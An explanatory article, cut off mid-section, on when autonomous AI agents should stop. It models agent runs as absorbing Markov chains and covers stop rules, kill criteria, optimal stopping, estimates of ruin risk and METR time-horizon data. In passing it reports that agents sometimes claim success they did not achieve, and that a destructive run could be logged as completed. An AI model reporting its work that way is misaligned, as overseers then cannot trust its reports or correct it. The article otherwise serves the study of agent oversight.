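# When an autonomous agent should stop: absorbing states, stop rules and removal from service

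## What an absorbing state is and what it means for an agent to stop

An absorbing state is a state that a process cannot leave once it has entered it. The term comes from probability theory, where the standard examples are a finished game and a patient who has died. An autonomous agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out a task through many actions without a person approving each one. It also moves from state to state, and a run, or one attempt at one task, ends when the agent completes the task, gives it back, or does damage that nobody can repair, or when someone halts it. If designers treat these endings as absorbing states, they can say exactly when a run is over and where a limit should halt the agent before a worse ending occurs.

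### The agent loop

The model inside most current agents is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or send a payment. The harness, ordinary software around the model, does that. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools.
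2. The model produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request such as "run this command and report the output".
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result, the observation, to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a message comes back in place of a tool call.

That message "signals a termination state in the agent loop", in Bolin's words, and control returns to the user. It may answer the request or only ask a question about it, and hundreds of tool calls can come before it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a different harness, with six phases and a check on whether the accumulated text has grown too long, but its loop also ends when the model delivers its output instead of taking another action.

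In this plain version, only the model's output ends a run. Builders usually add other exits. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists "when execution may stop" among the things a harness determines, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives a maximum number of iterations as a common stopping condition. Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines an agent harness as having a control mechanism that does not depend on the model's obedience. For example, a cap of 20 iterations in the harness code ends the run whatever the model produces, whereas the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt to stop after 20 attempts.

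### A run as a tree

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a full server. The agent lists the files and finds a folder of temporary files and another named "old". A decision tree is a diagram of what could happen next, with a branch for each action the agent could take and each way the world could respond. Its leaves are the ways the agent's run can end, and there are four kinds.

- **Finished.** The agent deletes the temporary files, checks that the company's website still works, and reports.
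- **Handed over.** The agent gives the task back to a person, undone or half done, and does not resume it. A refusal belongs here.
- **Stopped from outside.** An administrator sees the commands going past and kills the process. A fixed limit in the harness belongs here too, since it takes effect regardless of the model's output.
- **Ruin.** The agent deletes "old", which held the only copy of last year's invoices. The loss is irreversible.

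Ruin is an unusual leaf because the agent's loop may well continue after it. The agent can keep deleting files and send a cheerful final message. But no later command can restore the invoices, so the model of the run ends at the moment of loss.

A tree of possible outcomes works for a run of four or five steps but becomes too large for longer runs. If a delete command fails for lack of permission and the agent tries another, everything that could have followed the first attempt has to be repeated under the second. With three possible outcomes at each step, five steps give 243 paths and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion.

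Repetition of this kind is normal. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts the steps of 347 logged agent tasks into a few types, such as planning, exploring, executing and verifying, and counts which type followed which. Another execution step followed 68.0% of execution steps, and another exploration step followed 57.2% of exploration steps. If the next step depends only on the latest one, an agent that has just executed something has about a one in five chance of executing four more times in a row.

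### Folding the tree into a chain

Medical decision models face the same difficulty, since a patient can relapse any number of times. In *Markov Models in Medical Decision Making* (1993), Sonnenberg and Beck pointed out that decision trees handle repeated events badly and may force unrealistic simplifications. A Markov model instead places the patient in one of a finite number of health states at every moment and treats every event as a move from one state to another.

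The server agent folds up the same way. All the points in the tree at which it is looking through files become one state, "look". All the points at which it is deleting become another. What remains is a Markov chain: a set of states, with a probability for each move between them, in which the next state depends on the present state and not on the path that led there. With illustrative numbers:

| From | Look | Delete | Check | Finished | Handed over | Stopped | Ruin |
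|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Delete | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Check | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.40 in the "delete" row and "delete" column covers every retry, however many there are. Each of the four endings would also have a row, with a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere. A state with such a row is called absorbing. "Look", "delete" and "check" are transient states, which the process will eventually leave for good.

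*The 4/$\delta$ Bound* (2025), which applies the idea to a loop between a model and a program that checks its proofs, gives the two formal conditions for an absorbing chain. There must be at least one absorbing state, and from every state the process must be able to reach one in a finite number of steps. For agents the second condition is a real engineering requirement. An agent that alternates for ever between two failing commands, with no route to any ending, violates it, and an iteration cap repairs the fault. Mathematicians then sort the states so that the table of probabilities takes the form

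$$P = \begin{bmatrix} Q & R \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}$$

where $Q$ holds the moves among transient states, $R$ the moves from transient states into endings, $0$ the impossible moves back, and $I$ the endings staying where they are. The probability of each ending follows from $Q$ and $R$.

An agent's next action can depend on how it reached its current state, because the harness gives the model the history of the run at every step. A remark from ten steps ago can change what the agent does next. If the whole history were treated as the state, the assumption that only the current state matters would hold, but no state would ever occur twice and the chain would become the unmanageable tree again. A chain's usefulness therefore depends on finding a few states that summarise the history well enough.

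*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a way to test this. The method groups the steps in agents' logs into states, fits an absorbing chain with two endings (success and failure), and tests whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. On 15 artificial sets of logs with a longer memory built in, that test rejected the simple chain every time. A second test, based only on how many steps the runs took to end, never rejected it. So a chain can get the timing of endings right and still misdescribe what leads to them. The paper's main validation also used artificial logs, drawn from true Markov chains, and the paper says this does not prove that agents in service behave like one. *Your Agent Has a Genome* hints that some memory matters. The sequence plan, explore, plan was the only pattern with a statistically significant negative link to success, and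 a chain based only on the latest step cannot distinguish that sequence from other routes to a plan.

A Markov chain contains no choices, because the agent's habits are already inside its probabilities. A Markov decision process puts the choices back. It consists of

- a set of states $s$,
- a set of actions $a$ available in them,
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$,
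- rewards $R(s, a)$, numbers that score what each action in each state is worth.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and fixing the policy turns the decision process back into an ordinary Markov chain. Delivering the final message is one of the actions. In the decision process, a state $s$ is absorbing only if $P(s \mid s, a) = 1$ for *every* action $a$. An agent that is idle but could start work again with its next output has not reached an absorbing state, however long it stays idle.

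### Gambler's ruin

The oldest worked example of a process between two absorbing barriers (a barrier is a boundary made of absorbing states) concerns a gambler. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, sets it out as a Markov chain. A player holds $i$ units and bets one unit at a time, winning with probability $p$ and losing with probability $q = 1 - p$, and stops on reaching either a target of $N$ units or zero. Let $P_i$ be the chance of reaching the target first. After one bet the player holds either $i+1$ or $i-1$ units and faces the same problem afresh, so

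$$P_i = p\,P_{i+1} + q\,P_{i-1}, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad P_{i+1} - P_i = \frac{q}{p}\,(P_i - P_{i-1}).$$

Each further unit in hand adds $q/p$ times as much to the chance of winning as the unit before it did. Adding up those increments, with $P_0 = 0$ and $P_N = 1$ at the two barriers, gives

$$P_i = \frac{1 - (q/p)^i}{1 - (q/p)^N} \quad \text{if } p \neq q, \qquad P_i = \frac{i}{N} \quad \text{if } p = q.$$

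Suppose a player starts with 10 units, aims for 100, and wins each bet with probability 0.51. Then $q/p$ is about 0.961, its tenth power is 0.670 and its hundredth power 0.018, so the chance of reaching 100 is $0.330 / 0.982$, or about 0.336. Even with this edge, the player goes broke about 66% of the time, compared with 90% in a fair game.

Players leave with almost 34 units on average, more than three times the starting stake, which makes this an excellent game by the usual measure. But a minority of players win a lot, which raises the average so much that it doesn't reveal the ruin of others.

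Removing the target, so that the player stops only when broke, raises the chance of ruin just from 66% to 67%. Ruin usually happens early, while the stake is small and a short losing streak can wipe it out. A player who starts with 50 units has a 12% chance of ruin on the same bets. To cut the risk to 5% when starting with 10 units, the player would have to win about 57% of bets.

Knowing that each step is more likely to help than to harm is therefore little reassurance when an agent can reach an irreversible state. How close the agent works to that state, and for how long, can matter more than its success rate per step. If anything, the gambling analogy understates the risk. The gambler loses one unit at a time, while an agent can cause total loss with a single delete command. Sigman's bets are also independent of each other, but an agent's errors often are not. Once it has taken "old" to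 mean "not needed", every later step relies on that mistake.

### Pause, stop and removal

People use "stop" for several different things, which can be distinguished by whether the resulting state is absorbing. In A2A, a protocol for agents that pass tasks to one another, some stopped tasks can resume and others cannot. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* separates interrupted states, in which a task waits for input or authorisation, from terminal states (completed, cancelled, rejected and failed). A task in a terminal state cannot restart. If the user asks for a finished picture of a sailboat to be changed to red, for example, the agent opens a new task that refers to the old one. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* labels its task states in the same way.

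An interrupted task is paused, which is not an absorbing state, because the run continues once someone answers the agent's question. If nobody ever answers, the run has in effect ended without anyone deciding to end it. With a time limit on the wait, an unanswered pause becomes a definite stop.

A stop is absorbing only for the run. The same agent can begin another task a second later, with the same model, tools and faults. Removal from service is absorbing for the agent, because no further runs start. The conditions that trigger removal are called kill criteria, and they apply across many runs. Confusing the two levels leads to bad decisions. An operator who stops one run after it deletes a database may believe the problem is over while forty copies of the agent are working through the same instructions.

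The protocol's labels also show how much the record of a run can differ from how the run actually ended. "Completed" fits *finished*, "cancelled" fits *stopped from outside*, and "rejected" covers at least some cases of *handed over*. No label corresponds to ruin, so the run that destroyed the invoices would most likely be recorded as completed.

### Chosen barriers, imposed barriers and the hidden state

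In the gambler's game, the casino imposes the barrier at zero by refusing credit, and the player chooses the barrier at 100. Death is also an imposed barrier, and it is the absorbing state in *Dynamic risk stratification using Markov chain modelling*, a study of patients with heart failure. Designers choose most of the limits on an agent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a loop that ends when the agent achieves its goal or reaches a maximum number of turns, such as "stop after 5 tries". An operator can easily raise that cap to ten, but nobody can recover the deleted invoices.

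Designers cannot move an imposed barrier, so they put a chosen one in front of it. Suppose the gambler with the 51% bets decides to quit on falling to 5 units. Ruin is now impossible, but the chance of reaching 100 falls from about 34% to about 19%. In 15 games out of 100, the player quits when continuing would have led to a win. Each of those is a false stop, which ends a run that would have succeeded without harm. In another 66 games, quitting saves the last 5 units.

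The gambler can find out the current state by counting the money. On the server, the state that matters is whether "old" contains the only copy of something, and the agent, the harness and the administrator may all be unable to see that. Theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state changes according to the transition probabilities, and the decision-maker receives only observations that depend on it, such as file names, error codes and test output.

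Every stop rule, a condition fixed in advance that ends a run, acts on a proxy. A turn limit, for example, treats a high number of turns as a sign that the run is making no progress. The agent's own report is the most convenient proxy, but a poor one. Bolin describes the work as complete "from the agent's perspective", and Macedo describes agents that meet an obstacle and report a success that did not happen. Macedo proposes using ordinary code to check the agent's claim against the real state. Agents may seldom make such checks on their own. In the logs behind *Your Agent Has a Genome*, a verification step came directly after an execution step only 2.1% of the time.

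A check by ordinary code is a much better proxy than the agent's word, but it is still a proxy. On the server, a script could confirm that the disk has free space and that the website loads, and both checks would pass even if the invoices were gone. The script would not detect this missed stop, which is a run that continued when something should have ended it.

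## Calculating how a run will end and when stopping pays

A stop rule prevents some ruins and causes some false stops. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how the stopped runs would otherwise have ended. An operator can calculate the probability of each ending by modelling a run as an absorbing Markov chain, with transition probabilities estimated from the logs of past runs.

### From logs to the odds of each ending

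The procedure has five steps.

1. List the endings and a few transient states that cover everything the agent does before it reaches one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes each logged step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps into states.
2. For each state, count how often the next step led to each other state or ending, and divide by the total. The same paper adds one to every count first, so that a move missing from the logs gets a small probability instead of zero.
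3. Split the table into $Q$, the moves among transient states, and $R$, the moves into endings.
4. Compute the fundamental matrix $N = (I - Q)^{-1}$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of steps that a run now in state $i$ can expect to spend in state $j$ before it ends.
5. Compute $B = NR$. Its entries are the probabilities of each ending from each starting state.

The inverse in the fourth step is the sum of an infinite series. $Q^t$ holds the chances that the run is in each transient state after $t$ steps. The expected number of visits to each state is therefore given by $I + Q + Q^2 + \dots$, which sums to $(I-Q)^{-1}$ just as $1 + x + x^2 + \dots$ sums to $1/(1-x)$ for a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the expected visits to each state by the chance of ruin on each visit, then adding over the states, gives the chance that the run ends in ruin. *The 4/δ Bound* uses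 the same two formulas for its loop between a model and a proof checker.

Some runs in a log have no ending because a time limit or a crash cut them off. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the moves those runs made but adds no ending for them. If many runs are cut off, the estimated chances of success and failure at each step can be too low.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is either working or stuck, and its logs give this invented table.

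| From | Working | Stuck | Done | Handed over | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Stuck | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two columns are $Q$ and the last three are $R$, so

$$N = \begin{bmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.3 & 0.4 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = NR = \begin{bmatrix} 0.72 & 0.10 & 0.18 \\ 0.54 & 0.20 & 0.26 \end{bmatrix}.$$

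A run that starts in "working" lasts six steps on average, four of them working and two stuck. It finishes 72% of the time, goes back to a person 10% of the time and ends in ruin 18% of the time. The chance of ruin is only 2% on a working step and 5% on a stuck one, but it adds up over the run, and the two stuck steps contribute 10 of the 18 percentage points.

One remedy is to make the agent hand over to a person as soon as it gets stuck. The "stuck" row then has a 1 under "handed over" and zeros elsewhere. With this change, 45% of runs finish, 50% are handed over and 5% end in ruin.

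Out of 100 runs under this change, 50 get stuck at some point. If the agent carried on, 27 of those would finish, 10 would go back to a person anyway and 13 would end in ruin. The rule therefore makes 27 false stops to prevent 13 ruins.

A compromise is to toss a coin whenever a step leaves the agent still stuck, and hand over if it lands heads. This moves half of the 0.60 chance of staying stuck to "handed over", so the "stuck" row becomes 0.30, 0.30, 0, 0.35, 0.05. The chances of the three endings are then about 57%, 32% and 11%.

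If a run is limited to $d$ steps, the same matrices give the expected visits as $(I - Q^d)N$ instead of $N$. For the original agent with a limit of 10 steps, about 61% of runs finish, 8% go back to a person, 14% end in ruin and the limit cuts off the remaining 17%. More than half of the runs it cuts off are working at the time. If the agent gave up only when stuck, just often enough to keep the risk of ruin at 14%, about 64% of runs would finish.

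### The price of each ending

These rules trade finished runs against ruins, so which one is best depends on how the operator values each ending on a common scale. Let a finished run be worth $+1$, a hand-over $-0.1$ because it takes up somebody's time, and ruin $-L$.

| When the agent is stuck | Done | Handed over | Ruin | Value of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 72% | 10% | 18% | $0.71 - 0.18L$ |
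| Toss a coin | 57% | 32% | 11% | $0.54 - 0.11L$ |
| Hand over at once | 45% | 50% | 5% | $0.40 - 0.05L$ |

Carrying on is best if the loss from ruin equals the gain from one finished run ($L = 1$), and handing over at once is best if the loss is five times that gain ($L = 5$). All three rules tie at $L \approx 2.38$, and the coin toss is never strictly better than both of the others.

The Bellman equation, the basic equation of decision processes, explains why. Let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$ for an agent that makes the best choice from there on, and let $g(s)$ be the value of stopping in $s$. Then

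$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\, g(s),\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \Big\},$$

where $V$ at an ending is just the price of that ending. The best decision now depends on the value of later states, and that value assumes best decisions there too. For the stuck agent the equation reads

$$V(\text{Stuck}) = \max\{-0.1,\;\; 0.3\,V(\text{Working}) + 0.6\,V(\text{Stuck}) - 0.005 - 0.05L\}.$$

Handing over is worth $-0.1$. From the second row of $B$, carrying on is worth $0.54 - 0.1 \times 0.20 - 0.26L = 0.52 - 0.26L$. The two are equal when $L = 0.62/0.26 \approx 2.38$. At that $L$, tossing a coin to choose between them is worth the same as either action. At any other $L$, one action is better, and an agent that tosses a coin will sometimes take the worse one.

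This is an instance of the general threshold rule of optimal stopping: stop in exactly those states where stopping is worth at least as much as continuing and then choosing well. With three endings, the rule turns into a condition on the odds. If a finished run is worth $G$, a hand-over costs $c$ and ruin costs $L$, continuing is better when

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{done})}{\Pr(\text{ruin})} > \frac{L - c}{G + c},$$

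with both probabilities calculated from the present state. The stuck agent's odds are 0.54 to 0.26, or about 2 to 1. An agent that is working, and will hand over if it gets stuck, has odds of 9 to 1. That is good enough for any $L$ below 10. Above 10, the agent should return the task without taking a single step.

The condition does not include the steps already taken. An agent that has spent three hours on a task has no more reason to continue than one in the same state after three minutes. If each future step costs money, the operator subtracts that cost from the value of continuing.

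A common shortcut for the full calculation is to compare stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. This goes wrong when the benefit of a step comes later. One more step can free the stuck agent but cannot finish its task, so the shortcut makes it hand over at any $L$ above 0.1, although carrying on is better for $L$ up to 2.38. Similarly, the shortcut would stop an agent that has to read ten files before it can fix a fault, because reading only the first file gains it nothing.

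These calculations assume that the agent's state is observable. If the harness cannot detect whether the agent is stuck, it has to weight the value of each state by its probability. A monitor that predicts failure from the text of a run is one way to estimate these probabilities.

### Repeated exposure

An operator usually starts the same agent many times. If each run has a chance $r$ of ruin, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one ruin in $n$ runs is $1 - (1-r)^n$. A 1% chance per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one ruin over 100 runs. The agent that hands over as soon as it is stuck seemed cautious, at 5% per run, but after 14 runs the chance of at least one ruin is above 50%. For the agent that carries on, that chance passes 50% after four runs. To keep the chance of any ruin below 5% over a thousand runs, the chance per run must be below about 1 in 19,500.

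How much a 1% chance of ruin per run matters depends on whether ruin ends only that run or all later runs too. If each run works on a different customer's files, an average of one customer per hundred runs is harmed, and the operator can add up the losses. But if the first ruin closes the business or makes the operator withdraw the agent, it also prevents every later run.

Losing future runs can be enough to decide whether an agent should stop. Suppose a ruin does no damage in itself but ends the agent's service, and there is no shortage of similar tasks. An agent that carries on when stuck earns 0.71 per run and lasts about 5.6 runs, for a total of 3.9. An agent that hands over at once earns only 0.40 per run but lasts 20 runs, for a total of 8. Carrying on therefore earns about half as much over the agent's whole service, even though it earns nearly twice as much in a single run with no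 penalty for ruin.

Independence is a strong assumption, because runs of one agent share a model, a prompt and often a fault. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when repeated trials share a hidden condition, all of them succeed together more often than the independent formula predicts. The same argument applies to avoiding ruin, so for a given average risk, a shared cause makes 63% an upper limit on the chance of any ruin in 100 runs. In the extreme case, 1% of set-ups have a wrong setting that ruins every run, and the rest are harmless. An operator with one set-up then has only a 1% chance of any ruin in 100 runs, but in that case all 100 are ruined. Spreading the runs over time gives the operator a chance to notice the problem after the first one.

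### Minimising cost or capping the risk

The operator can assign a cost $L$ to ruin and minimise the total expected cost. This makes every trade-off explicit, but $L$ is hard to set because some losses, such as last year's invoices, have no market price. The alternative is to cap the probability of ruin and get as much value as possible from the agent within that cap.

The two approaches can favour different rules. Suppose the operator allows ruin in at most 11% of runs. Carrying on would exceed that limit. Handing over at once is allowed, but it leaves most of the permitted risk unused and finishes only 45% of runs. The coin toss, which was not strictly best under any penalty for ruin, finishes 57%. With a cap of 10%, a coin with slightly different odds would finish 55%. Randomising helps under a cap because it lets the agent use exactly the permitted risk.

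A cap on ruin also implies a value for $L$, the weight given to a ruin, even if nobody states it. Between 5% and 18%, each extra percentage point of permitted ruin adds about two percentage points of finished runs in place of hand-overs, and choosing a cap in that range amounts to setting $L$ to 2.38. Below 5%, the agent can comply only by declining some tasks at the start, and the implied $L$ rises to 10. An operator who chose a 3% cap but would strongly object to weighing one ruin as ten finished runs has chosen the wrong cap.

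Caps on the risk of ruin have two weaknesses. They treat a risk just under the limit as no worse than zero, so the agent has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. A cap on each run also does little to limit the total risk over a thousand runs, so an operator who cares about the total has to cap that and divide it among the runs. It is reasonable to combine a cap on the whole period of service with a penalty for ruin, so that the agent also avoids risks below the cap when they are easy to avoid.

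Some people would rather give ruin an infinite penalty, or no number at all, but an infinite penalty makes it impossible to rank the options by expected value. The standard objection is that it forbids all action, because every action carries some chance of ruin. Returning the task also carries some chance of ruin, since the person who takes over may delete the wrong folder, or the full server may crash while the task waits. Every option therefore has an expected value of minus infinity.

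The objection rules out an infinite price on ruin, but an operator can still treat ruin as special. One option is a very large finite price, which is usually closer to how organisations behave. A company that declines to pay 1,000 a year for backups that would remove a 1% yearly chance of losing its records has valued those records at less than 100,000. Another option is to cap the probability of ruin at a small positive level. A cap of zero would forbid any action with some chance of ruin, just as an infinite price would.

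Changing the chain is often better than debating how large the penalty for ruin should be. If the harness gives the agent read-only access to the folder, or copies the folder before any deletion, the probability of that kind of ruin falls to zero or nearly zero. The agent can then keep trying when it is stuck, even if the penalty for losing the folder is enormous.

### What the chain forgets

The worked example assumed that an agent stuck for ten steps has the same prospects as one that just got stuck. Suppose instead that the true process has two stuck states.

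| From | Working | Still stuck | Done | Handed over | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just stuck | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Still stuck | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An agent that has just got stuck usually recovers on the next step, but one that doesn't recover then rarely recovers later. If an analyst labels both the newly stuck and the still stuck states "stuck", a long log from this agent gives exactly the original table. It also gives the correct average run length and the correct percentages for the three endings (72%, 10% and 18%).

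The simple chain leads to the wrong decision. For any $L$ between about 1.3 and 3.8, the best rule is to allow one step after the agent gets stuck and hand over if it is still stuck. Under this rule, 64% of runs finish, 25% are handed over and 11% are ruined. At $L = 2.38$, where the simple chain's rules were tied, a run under this rule is worth 0.36 instead of 0.28. The simple chain could not include this rule because it had no "still stuck" state.

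The analyst can fix this by putting the relevant history into the state. A counter of failed attempts does this for the example, though each extra piece of history multiplies the number of states and leaves less data for each. Given enough runs, the memory test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* would show that the simple chain is inadequate. The paper advises against drawing conclusions from a fitted chain that fails its tests until the analyst has split the logs, chosen new features or used a richer model. Splitting the logs is also the remedy when the probabilities change over time, for example because the operator changed the model halfway through.

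### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

The simplest chain has one transient state, so its hazard, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents behave roughly like this. If they do, a run's chance of failing next does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

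Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software tasks and measures how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time. Under a constant hazard the 50% horizon $h$ is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

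$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Setting $S(t) = 0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord's explanation for the decline in success was that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from early mistakes.

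The measured ratios are lower than 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of the data, reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

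A more recent model deviates further from a constant hazard. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, so the ratio is at most 0.19. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been over five hours. The bound is uncertain because METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

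By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted a Weibull distribution, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, to the same kind of data. The hazard is constant if the shape $k$ is 1, falls over time if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A ratio of 0.19 corresponds to a shape of about 0.69. If this were true of single runs, it would be a reason for patience, since an agent that had survived a long time would be less likely to fail in the next minute.

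However, a low ratio can also arise when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 40 hours. The success rate over all tasks falls to 80% at about 42 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours and 56 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The hazard only seems to fall because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

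METR fits a curve of the form $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^\beta)$, for which the ratio of the two horizons is $4^{-1/\beta}$. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever this ratio is a quarter or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The ratio of 0.19 therefore rules out a constant hazard shared by all tasks, if the measurement holds up, but it does not show that hazards fall during a task.

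Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted new statistical models to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. These results conflict with the constant-hazard model, which assumes that each extra minute of human time adds the same risk.

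Repeated runs of the same task can at least partly separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. Plotted against task length, the curve for "both succeed" is therefore the single-run curve shifted by one doubling. The shift is larger if the hazard falls during a task, because doubling the length then lowers the chance of success less than requiring a second success does, and smaller if the hazard rises.

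Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with a 95% interval wholly on the falling side. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models all had intervals wholly on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. The newer release is less clear, because none of its ten strongest models has an interval wholly on the rising side once the analysis uses only tasks that people were timed on.

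These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty. Even if these assumptions held, the results could mean either that errors compound as a run goes on or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

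So the horizon data give an operator no good reason to be more or less patient with a run because it has lasted a long time. They also measure the wrong event for this purpose, since METR scores a task after the agent has finished. The scores therefore don't show when the decisive mistake happened, and most test failures are harmless.

An operator with step-by-step logs can estimate the hazard of a chosen event directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the hazard of an agent making a claim that ends its run. In the fitted model, each step has its own baseline hazard, which the experimental conditions can raise or lower, and runs that reach step 20 without a claim are treated as censored. The same method would work for ruin, although mixing easy and hard tasks would again make the hazard seem to fall.

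### Ruin that the logs hardly contain

The risk of ruin per run matters most in these calculations and is also the hardest number to estimate. Suppose an operator has logs of 300 runs, none of which ended in ruin. If the true risk were 1% per run, a record this clean would occur about 5% of the time, so the operator can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1%. At a 1% risk, the chance of at least one ruin in the next hundred runs is still 63%. The 95% upper limit on the risk is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

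Adding one to every count does not solve the problem. In a chain with two transient states and two endings, a state that the agent visited 100 times without any ruin gets an estimated ruin probability of 1/104, or nearly 1% per step. Over a run of six steps, that comes to almost 6%, all of it from the correction. If ruin is treated as infinitely bad, the correction alone would be enough to rule out any action by the agent.

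Small errors also grow over a run, because it visits each state several times. In the worked example, raising the chance of ruin on a working step from 2% to 3% raises the chance for the whole run from 18% to about 21%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for such effects and calculates an uncertainty interval for each entry of the table. For one "retry" state in its examples, the estimated chance of going straight to success is 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. In tests on artificial logs, its fitted chains predicted the share of runs that had succeeded by each step to within 5.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare success rates, but far too coarse to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

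Extending a curve from the middle of the data is no better. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. Such errors carry over in full to the threshold rule. If the true risk of ruin is ten times the estimate, the loss from ruin that justifies stopping is about a tenth of what the operator thinks.

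It is better to count the events that come just before ruin, because they are more frequent. If 12 of the 300 clean runs included an attempt to delete a folder that had no backup, and an inspection shows that about a quarter of such folders hold the only copy of something, the risk is near 1% per run, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The estimate depends on the list of precursors and leaves out any route to ruin that nobody has thought of.

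Estimation becomes harder once a stop rule is in force. If every agent hands over as soon as it gets stuck, the logs no longer show what stuck agents do next, so the operator cannot tell from them whether a newer model would have recovered. The operator can keep the "stuck" row of the table up to date by letting some stuck runs continue on a copy of the server, where a deleted folder does no harm.

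## Defining the end of an episode when training an agent

So far an agent's transition probabilities have been fixed numbers in a table, but training changes them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The programmer has to specify when an episode ends and what the ending is worth, and a mistake in either can produce an agent that stops too early, too late or not at all.

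### How training code represents an ending

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an absorbing state as one that leads back to itself with zero reward. The zero is an addition to the definition in probability theory. It is there because the algorithm maximises the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

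The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Every reward after the episode ends is zero, so the same formula works for episodes of any length.

Programs rarely simulate the loop. In Gymnasium, a common interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, each step returns two flags. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, "terminated" means the agent reached an ending that is part of the task, such as a goal or a failure, and "truncated" means something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the episode short. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) uses a third notation, which sets the discount to 0 on the transition that ends the episode so that later rewards don't count.

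### The discount factor as a chance of continuing

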